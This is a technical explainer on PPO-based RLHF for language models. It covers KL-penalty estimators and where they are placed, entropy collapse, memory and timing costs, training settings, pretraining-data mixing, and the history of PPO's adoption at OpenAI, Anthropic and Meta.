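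Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief on evidence, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, or the belief before the evidence. The evidence is exp(r/β), and π* is the posterior, or updated belief. Training the policy to minimise KL(π ‖ π*) is then variational inference, which means finding the distribution closest to the posterior among those the model can represent.

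They argue that, without a penalty, maximising reward gives all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, or to several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every answer. They call this distribution collapse and see it as a flaw in the objective, separate from errors in the reward. They also point out that some methods outside reinforcement learning minimise a divergence from a target distribution and work about as well. They conclude from this that minimising the divergence explains the success of RLHF more than maximising the reward does.

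That conclusion goes further than the algebra, which only shows that the two descriptions have the same solution. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain the observation that reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The account also gives little help in choosing settings. Its practical value is that it separates the question of whether π* is a good target from the question of how close training gets to it.

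PPO can stop well short of the target policy π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of π* by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still significantly below this estimate at the same divergence, but longer training largely closed the gap.

### In what sense the penalty is an entropy bonus

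Stiennon and colleagues say that the KL penalty "acts as an entropy bonus". The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the penalty splits into two parts:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β Σ π log π + β Σ π log π_ref = β H(π) + β E_π[log π_ref]

E_π is the average over the policy's samples. The first part is an entropy bonus with weight β. The second rewards the policy for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. In the "yes", "no", "perhaps" example from the first section, training had moved the policy to probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of that policy is 0.639 and the average of log π_ref is −0.836. They add up to −0.197, which is the negative of the KL divergence.

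An explicit entropy bonus has only the first part. Up to a constant, it is the same as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token the same probability. If the reference model gives "America" a probability of 0.99 after "the United States of", the KL penalty pushes the policy towards 0.99, even when this lowers the policy's entropy. The entropy bonus pushes the policy to spread probability over the whole vocabulary, even though most tokens would be nonsense there. If an entropy bonus with weight 0.5 replaced the penalty in the three-answer table, the best policy would give "no" and "perhaps" a probability of 0.47 each, losing their original 3:2 ratio.

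Ziegler and colleagues tested this difference by running their sentiment task with an entropy bonus and no KL penalty. The outputs varied more from sample to sample but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" recurring under every excerpt. The classifier's average score was as high as before. An entropy bonus can therefore keep a policy random without keeping its outputs close to natural language.

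### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF puts the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO popularised adding it to the loss as a separate term. When the penalty is in the reward, it affects the policy through the advantages, so a token can lose credit for divergence later in the answer. A separate loss term contributes to the gradient directly, and each token's term covers only the divergence at that token.

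Whether the KL penalty goes in the loss or the reward matters because changing the policy's weights affects the average divergence in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy samples that answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that a penalty in the loss accounts only for the first effect, and a penalty in the reward only for the second. Whether the omission matters depends on the formula used to estimate the divergence.

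John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described three such formulas in 2020. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) sets them out in terms of the log-ratio. With x = π_ref/π for the sampled token, they are

k1 = −log x

k2 = ½ (log x)²

k3 = x − 1 − log x

For the policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the reference model with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their values are:

| Sampled token | x | k1 | k2 | k3 |
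|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| no | 3 | −1.099 | 0.603 | 0.901 |
| perhaps | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average over the policy | | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

The true divergence is 0.197, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly off. Individual values of k3 are never negative and vary less than those of k1, with a standard deviation of 0.24 here against 0.55, so k3 is often the better choice for monitoring a run. An estimator that is right on average can still give the wrong gradient when used for training.

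When the k1 estimate of the KL divergence is in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the term adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. Putting k1 in the reward instead gives the correct KL gradient on average, because the only part it omits is that same ∇log π term.

With k3 in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. In the table, the policy overuses "yes" and underuses "no". The k3 deduction for "yes" is below average, so training would make "yes" even more probable, while the large deduction for "no" would make it even rarer. With k1, "yes" loses reward and "no" gains some, which correctly pushes the policy back towards the reference model. In the loss, k3 does pull the policy towards the reference model, but its average gradient at each token is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

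Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with each combination of k1 and k3, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
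| k3 in the loss | That of the reversed divergence | Stable |

Putting k1 in the reward led to better models than the other stable version did. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on maths tests and 19% higher on college science questions, while Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. The experiments used a critic-free relative of PPO, so they don't measure the effect in PPO itself. However, the derivation doesn't depend on the critic, and it supports the older RLHF practice of putting the plain log-ratio in the reward.

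*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that k2 in the loss also has a correct average gradient, even though its value is slightly wrong. This gradient covers only the divergence at the token itself and leaves out the token's influence on later text. The paper proposes a hybrid that reports k3's value and uses k2's gradient. All these guarantees require answers sampled from the current policy. PPO no longer meets that condition from the second gradient step on a batch, so the penalty's gradient also becomes approximate.

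### Why entropy collapses

During reinforcement learning, a policy's next-token probabilities tend to become more concentrated. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time the agent had largely stopped exploring. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports a steeper fall under GRPO, from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue that many policy gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy as they learn, and find that details such as numerical precision also have a large effect.

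Rewarding a token raises its probability, and whether this narrows or widens the distribution depends on how probable it already was. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived the threshold. If training raises a token's logit (the raw output that the network converts into a probability) by a small amount ε, the entropy changes by approximately

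ΔH ≈ −ε p (H + log p)

where p is the token's probability. Entropy falls if p is above e^(−H) and rises if p is below it. For the distribution 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 the threshold is about 0.53, so rewarding "yes" narrows the distribution and rewarding "no" widens it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. A full gradient step also changes the other logits, so the exact condition compares p(H + log p) with its average over the vocabulary.

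The average of this comparison over the policy's own samples is zero, so entropy would not tend to fall if advantages were unrelated to probability. In practice, a model's likely answers are more often correct than its unlikely ones. Training therefore mostly rewards likely tokens, so the policy explores less and produces fewer unlikely successes to reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the threshold by blocking the updates of selected tokens in correct answers. Entropy rose out of control when they blocked tokens above the threshold, and fell continuously when they blocked those below it. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, and reported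 that this exactly matched measured changes in entropy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the entropy changes from one step to the next, and notes that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent.

The main purpose of PPO's clipped loss is to make training more efficient by reusing data, but the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that taking more gradient steps per batch, whether through smaller minibatches or repeated passes, made entropy collapse considerably faster and generally lowered test scores. Sampling more answers per prompt made little difference.

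### Entropy spent, reward gained

Cui and colleagues found a regular relation between entropy H and test performance R in runs that did nothing to preserve entropy:

R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues studied 11 models and three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME), with the KL coefficient set to zero. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and performance rose by 76% of its eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

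PPO was not among the three algorithms. The formula also describes a correlation, and performance and entropy might both follow from growing confidence in correct answers. If low entropy limits performance, preserving entropy should allow further gains. Cui and colleagues tried this by restricting updates for the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. One version, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to those tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, KL-Cov averaged 40.6 over seven maths tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.6 for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 52.2, compared with 45.8 for GRPO. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more, gave averages of 38.8 and 47.2.

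Wang and colleagues also ran PPO. Their two methods remove from the update the tokens with the most extreme effects on entropy, judged either against the rest of the batch or against the vocabulary. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | DAPO500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.15 | 13.75 | 40.98 |
| PPO, filtered against the batch | 16.56 | 15.31 | 46.12 |
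| PPO, filtered against the vocabulary | 17.60 | 15.21 | 44.50 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, and DAPO500 is a set of 500 problems held out from the training data. Every score improved, with gains of 3.5 to 5 points on DAPO500. But this was a small demonstration with one model. The results include accuracy but not entropy, so they don't establish that PPO improved because its entropy stayed higher.

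Other comparisons cast doubt on high entropy as a goal in itself. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that their ranking by final score did not match their ranking by entropy. One of them, GTPO, reached nearly zero entropy early and still solved 71% of the MATH500 test problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a model of the same size, the accuracy of Clip-Cov, Cui and colleagues' other method, dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew to the length limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which performance improved when entropy was deliberately minimised. A rapid fall in entropy is a useful warning that exploration is ending, but higher entropy does not by itself mean a better model.

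### Do explicit entropy bonuses help?

The plain entropy bonus has mostly given disappointing results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of constraining the policy in PPO-based RLHF. The entropy bonus was very sensitive to its coefficient and implementation, and some runs with it failed. When it worked, it had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, so the paper recommended the penalty.

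Work on reasoning models has found similar problems. The Skywork researchers observed that the effect of an entropy bonus depended strongly on its coefficient and the training data. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO stopped improving after roughly 175 steps with or without a plain bonus, and with the bonus its entropy began to fluctuate wildly. Cui and colleagues also found the standard bonus ineffective.

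A large vocabulary probably explains part of this. Suppose a policy is certain of the next token, and the bonus leads it to spread 1% of the probability evenly over 50,000 other tokens. Entropy rises from zero to about 0.16, nearly the level Verma's search agent had at the start of its run. But at that rate, a 300-token answer has a 95% chance of containing at least one random token. The bonus rewards this randomness in the same way as useful variety, such as trying a second method of solving a problem.

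More selective controls have done better. The Skywork researchers stabilised entropy and improved test scores by adjusting the entropy coefficient during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proposes a modified bonus, AEnt, which kept entropy stable and gave the best results on five of six tests. Petrenko and colleagues changed the advantages or the clipping limits instead of adding a bonus, and report that their models were easier to train on new tasks afterwards.

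### Why many reasoning runs drop the KL penalty

Cui and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, as did Wang and colleagues, who followed earlier work and gave no reason of their own. Several reasons are plausible.

One reason to drop the KL penalty is that a program can often check answers in maths and programming, so there is no reward model whose judgements become unreliable on unfamiliar text. This removes one of the two purposes that Stiennon and colleagues gave for the penalty. The other purpose was to preserve entropy, but Cui and colleagues found that a standard reference penalty did not prevent entropy collapse in these runs. The formula for π* suggests why. With a small β, even the ideal policy puts nearly all its probability on correct answers, and a β large enough to prevent this also holds back learning. Shah and colleagues got higher scores with lower values of β. Dropping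 the penalty also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory and run it on every answer.

The penalty still helps when the training data is out of date. Large systems often generate answers and update the policy at the same time, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on arithmetic puzzles. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a very small one (β = 0.005) kept it stable, whether it was added to the reward using the k1 estimator or to the loss using k3.

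## What does a full PPO run need?

A classic RLHF run uses four neural networks. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen.

| Model | Job | Usual starting point | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | SFT model | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Reward model | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | No |
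| Reward model | Scores complete answers | Earlier training on preferences | No |

The old policy doesn't need its own network, because the clipped loss uses only the probabilities the software recorded for that policy's tokens.

### Memory for 7 billion parameters

A trained network takes up far more memory than a frozen one. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 16 bytes per parameter for training in mixed precision, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, with the popular optimiser Adam:

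- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

A frozen network needs only 2 bytes per parameter, to store the weight. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic take 112 GB each and the two frozen models take 14 GB each, or 252 GB in total. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model would need 112 GB. The large GPUs in these experiments hold 80 GB each.

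Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. This memory grows with the batch size and the length of the text. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate it at 60 GB for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Recomputing most activations when needed, instead of storing them, reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. Generation also needs memory to cache results from the tokens already written.

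Sharding splits the weights, gradients and optimiser data across GPUs. In ordinary parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy, which takes 120 GB per GPU for a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that splitting everything over 64 GPUs reduces this to 1.9 GB each but increases communication by 50%. Splitting the four 7-billion-parameter models over eight GPUs would take 31.5 GB per GPU, leaving room for activations.

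Adapters reduce the total memory needed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network and trains small matrices added to its layers, which removes almost all the gradients and optimiser data. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured 68 GB for PPO with adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, including activations for a batch of one. It gave a scaled-up estimate of 220 GB for full PPO, which is lower than the 16-byte count would give.

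Adapters also let models share weights. Switching off the adapters turns the policy back into the reference model and the critic back into the reward model. This saved about 20% of the memory without hurting performance. Santacroce and colleagues then put all four models on one network, with separate adapters for the policy and the critic. They used the freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per answer by up to 65%.

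The shared version did better than ordinary adapters with Llama but worse with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its average win rate against the other methods, as judged by GPT-4, was 55.5% with Llama, compared with 50.7% for ordinary adapters. With the smaller model, it was 52.3%, compared with 56.6%. Using a single adapter for both the policy and the critic did worse than SFT on Llama (46.5% against 48.6%). Santacroce and colleagues did not run full PPO because of its cost, so their results don't show how much using adapters reduces quality.

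Another option is to use a smaller critic and reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter versions of both for every InstructGPT policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. By the 16-byte count, this cuts the memory for the largest run from about 6,300 GB to 3,260 GB. They also found that reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for a critic. GRPO drops the critic, which would save 112 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example.

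### One batch through the system

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, describe an open-source training library and give timings for one pass of PPO over 1,024 prompts with Llama 2 models:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters, 16 GPUs | 70 billion parameters, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answers | 263 s | 2,253 s |
| Compute log-probabilities and rewards | 33 s | 323 s |
| Update the policy and critic | 171 s | 1,801 s |
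| Copy the new weights to the generation software | 4 s | 112 s |
| Total | 471 s | 4,489 s |

These stages carry out the PPO iteration described earlier. In the second stage, all four networks run over the finished answers, and the software computes the KL penalties and advantages from their outputs.

Generation is usually the slowest stage. It took 56% of the time for the smaller model here and 50% for the larger one, even with software designed to speed it up. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports a share above 68%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and 15 to 20 minutes per generation step for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. But when Hu and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model on an older library, DeepSpeed-Chat, the gradient updates took slightly longer than generation.

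Generating answers is slow mainly because the GPU has to read the model's weights and the key-value cache again for every new token, so memory speed limits it more than arithmetic speed. Answers also vary in length, and *OPPO* (2025) points out that a few long ones can hold up the whole training step.

How the models are placed on GPUs also matters. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes how OpenRLHF can spread them over separate GPUs, whereas verl runs all stages on one shared pool. Sharing can leave too little memory for generating many answers at once. Hu and colleagues measured their library, OpenRLHF, at 1.8 to 2.5 times the speed of DeepSpeed-Chat, which shares GPUs, but part of that gain came from faster generation software.

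### The settings of two documented runs

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation experiment from scratch and published their code, models and training logs. Their settings and InstructGPT's were:

| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues | Guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per batch | 512 | 512 | Noisy gradients |
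| Minibatches per pass | 8 | 1 | Noisy gradients, if few and large |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 | Overfitting to old answers, if few |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | Large changes from one batch |
| λ | not reported | 0.95 | Noisy advantages |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.05 | Drift from the SFT model |
| Policy learning rate | tuned for each model size | 3 × 10^−6 | Divergence |
| Critic learning rate | 9 × 10^−6 (5 × 10^−6 for the largest policy) | 3 × 10^−6 | A critic that lags behind or becomes unstable |
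| Critic's starting weights | reward model | reward model | Poor advantages early on |

InstructGPT's run used 256,000 answers in 500 batches and took 4,000 gradient steps. The summarisation run used a million answers and took about 7,800 steps. All the ratios are 1 at the first step on each batch, so clipping can affect only seven of every eight steps in InstructGPT's run and three of every four in the summarisation run.

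Ouyang and colleagues tested several of these choices. Among batch sizes from 64 to 1,024, people rated the results of 512 highest. Minibatches of 32 worked slightly better than 64, but the final runs used 64 because it made better use of the GPUs. Ratings were poor with β at 0 or 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. For the two smaller policies, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10^−6 diverged.

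A critic initialised from the reward model can already judge text, but its first predictions are still poor because the reward model's training uses only the output at the end marker. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the output was −4.87 at the first token, mostly negative at the tokens in between, and 0.65 at the end marker. The critic has to learn to predict the final reward at all of these tokens. OpenRLHF therefore keeps the policy fixed at the start while the critic trains, and gives the critic a higher learning rate.

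### Code-level details

In the robot experiments described earlier, Engstrom and colleagues found that extras in OpenAI's code mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They listed nine extras and tested four of them in all 16 combinations, with five random seeds each and a separate search for the best learning rate. Reward scaling, a falling learning rate and the method of setting the initial weights each had a significant effect, and the best scores in the search required all three.

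Some of the nine have no obvious use in language models. A pretrained model already has its initial weights, and its input is text, which needs none of the rescaling that robot sensor readings do. Limits on the gradient's size, clipping of the critic's predictions and control of the reward's scale do carry over. Language models also need details of their own, and Huang and colleagues list more than 20. Four of them show how small choices can break a run:

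- **Dropout is off.** Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. With it on, the same token gets a different probability each time, so the ratios are not 1 at the first step and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.
- **Padding has its own token.** Software pads short answers to a common length and ignores the padding in the loss. If the end marker doubles as padding, the model never learns to stop.
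- **An answer without an end marker scores −1.** The reward model's score is meaningless without the marker. The fixed penalty also discourages rambling.
- **The software normalises the advantages.** It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that the size of a step doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation as well is optional. In Huang and colleagues' test, this made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. For summaries of similar length, it made no clear difference to the judge's preference.

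### Did the replication work?

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used the same learning rate at every stage, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models both beat the 1.3-billion model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, but they also won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

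This is good evidence that the recipe works outside OpenAI and improves with model size. The 80% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's original figures, which came from human labellers.

Training was unreliable at the smallest size, 1 billion parameters. Two of the four runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs had a higher reward than the others, even after subtracting the KL penalty. The reward model was probably part of the problem, because at this size it agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% at the larger sizes.

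### Mixing in pretraining text

PPO made InstructGPT better at following instructions but worse at several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data:

objective = RLHF objective + c × average log-probability of pretraining text

For each minibatch, the software computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient, multiplies the pretraining gradient by c = 27.8, and adds the two. The run used eight pretraining examples for every answer, which doubled the training time. With four per answer, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text.

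The 175-billion-parameter models had these scores when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

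F1 measures overlap with correct answers, and BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. PPO-ptx recovered most or all of the loss on each test, with little change in how much labellers liked the model's answers. It recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. An SFT model scored 15.8, which suggests that imitation training caused much of the loss.

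A stronger KL penalty did not replace the need for pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, on their smallest model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to the policy's own answers to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of language.

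### Current defaults

Libraries have largely settled on one pass over each batch, a clipping range of 0.2 and small learning rates. verl's *Config Explanation* lists one pass, minibatches of 256 and an entropy coefficient of zero (0.001 in an earlier version). verl's Chinese-language settings guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, gave a default policy learning rate of 10^−6 in July 2026. For its own 7-billion-parameter test run, the OpenRLHF team used one pass, batches of 1,024 answers and minibatches of 128. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10^−7, and the critic's was 18 times as high.

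*PPO Trainer* includes a minimal example for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, that uses one pass and one minibatch. The model therefore takes only one gradient step per batch. Every ratio is 1 at that step, apart from rounding errors, so clipping has no effect. The example only checks that the software runs, and anyone who copies its settings for real training is using a plain policy gradient with a critic.

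### What to monitor

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score | It stays flat, or rises while independent ratings fall |
| KL divergence from the reference model | It climbs quickly or far exceeds that of comparable runs |
| Entropy | It drops to near zero early in training, or rises without limit |
| Clipped fraction, the share of tokens for which clipping removes the gradient | It is high, which suggests that the steps are too large |
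| Value loss, the critic's squared error | It jumps or keeps growing |
| Answer length | It drifts towards the length limit, or answers stop ending properly |

Logging the reward model's score separately from the KL penalty helps, since their sum can hide a large change in either. The value loss depends on the scale of the reward, so comparing it between runs with different reward models means little. Diagnosing a failed run usually requires several of these measurements together. It also requires reading the answers, which is how Huang and colleagues discovered the missing spaces.

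## Why did PPO become the default?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback started without PPO. In June 2017, a month before PPO came out, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with a reward model learned from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. For the policy updates, they used A2C on the Atari games and TRPO on the robots. They wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could do this, but they chose policy gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and such methods had coped with changing rewards before.

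Later that year, OpenAI released its PPO code in Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning programs. PPO was already the company's default reinforcement learning algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance". The evidence came from the robot and Atari tests described earlier, not from language tasks. OpenAI soon added PPO2, a GPU version that ran about three times as fast on Atari.

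### First uses on language models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They took PPO2 from Baselines, chose the batch size, learning rate, discount factor and number of passes, and left everything else at its default value. Other options existed, such as the modified form of Q-learning that earlier work on dialogue had used to learn from human preferences. Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient.

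After training with 5,000 human comparisons per task, the model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description. Labellers also preferred its positive continuations 77% of the time to those of a policy trained on a sentiment classifier's score. That second test compared two sources of reward, so it isn't evidence about the choice of algorithm.

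Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the text's first three sentences.

The 2020 summarisation project kept PPO but changed much of the rest of the training method. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, worked more closely with their labellers and collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training. They also gave the critic its own network, which led to higher rewards than sharing a network with the policy.

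The dataset had 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. The researchers held out about 5% of the posts for validation and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. To evaluate a model, labellers chose between its summary and the poster's. The 61% win rate given earlier for the 1.3-billion-parameter model comes from this test. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback won about 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

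The training also carried over to news articles, which the models had not learned to summarise. On the same seven-point scale:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation on news | 300 | 5.40 |
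| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |

These are strong results for training on human feedback, but they don't isolate PPO's contribution. Labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and collecting an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for the imitation-trained models was too expensive, so some of the gap may come from the extra human effort.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which generates N summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When they matched the two methods on average reward, labellers found the summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the SFT model. In practice, the methods differ in when they use compute. Training the larger model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, but afterwards it needed to write only one summary per post, rather than N.

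### InstructGPT and the products that followed

InstructGPT applied the same method to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and had labellers compare their answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a result that attracted attention. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4) when GPT-3's prompt contained examples of following instructions.

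GPT-3 was a fairly easy baseline to beat, since OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Ouyang and colleagues also thought their test prompts probably put it at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. But the results hardly changed with prompts written for GPT-3, or with a second group of labellers who had produced no training data.

The comparison with the SFT model better shows what reward modelling and PPO added. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks with written instructions, won 30% and 27% of the time against the same model.

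The gain also took little computation compared with pretraining. The largest PPO run, including its pretraining text, used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning used 4.9, and GPT-3's pretraining had used 3,640. A company that already had a large model could therefore add PPO with less than 2% of the computation it had used for pretraining.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI applied the same steps to conversations, again with PPO, and repeated them several times. Anthropic had already published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in April 2022. The paper follows the summarisation project's approach and applies PPO to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model.

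*Llama 2* (2023) calls PPO "the standard in RLHF literature", but Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four RLHF versions of its chat model. This method draws several answers to each prompt, picks the one with the highest reward and trains on it as in SFT. Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling after the fourth version. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, or about 18 to 37 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model at about 330 seconds per iteration.

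### Reasons stated and reasons inferred

The methods sections of the three main OpenAI papers on language models (2019, 2020 and 2022) name PPO without arguing for it. The reasons that developers did give came from other papers, and some applied to other tasks. Later explanations fill the gap:

| Reason | Who gave it | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement and tune | OpenAI in 2017, about robots and games | The choice of PPO over TRPO and ACER |
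| Tolerates a changing reward | Christiano and colleagues in 2017, about policy gradients | The choice of policy gradients in general |
| Stabilises training | Anthropic in 2022 | The choice of PPO over a plain policy gradient |
| Needs only ordinary gradients | Inferred for language models | The choice of PPO over TRPO |
| Tolerates large networks and noisy rewards | Inferred | The choice of PPO for RLHF |
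| Learns from fresh samples | Inferred | The choice of reinforcement learning over a fixed dataset |
| In-house experience | Inferred | The early use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Published code and settings | Inferred | The spread to other developers |

Wolfe gives a typical later account in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, arguing that an algorithm should be general, data-efficient, robust and simple, and that TRPO meets the first two conditions while PPO meets all four. This explains well why nobody scaled up TRPO. It explains less well why PPO was chosen over A2C, which also uses ordinary gradients and is simpler than PPO. PPO's advantage over A2C is that it can reuse each batch for several gradient steps.

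The evidence that PPO is robust is mixed. PPO worked on networks thousands of times larger than those in the 2017 tests, with reward models that were often wrong. But InstructGPT's smaller policies diverged at higher learning rates, and Anthropic's researchers stopped some runs early because training had become unstable, especially with smaller models. They cited only the original PPO paper as evidence that PPO has a stabilising effect.

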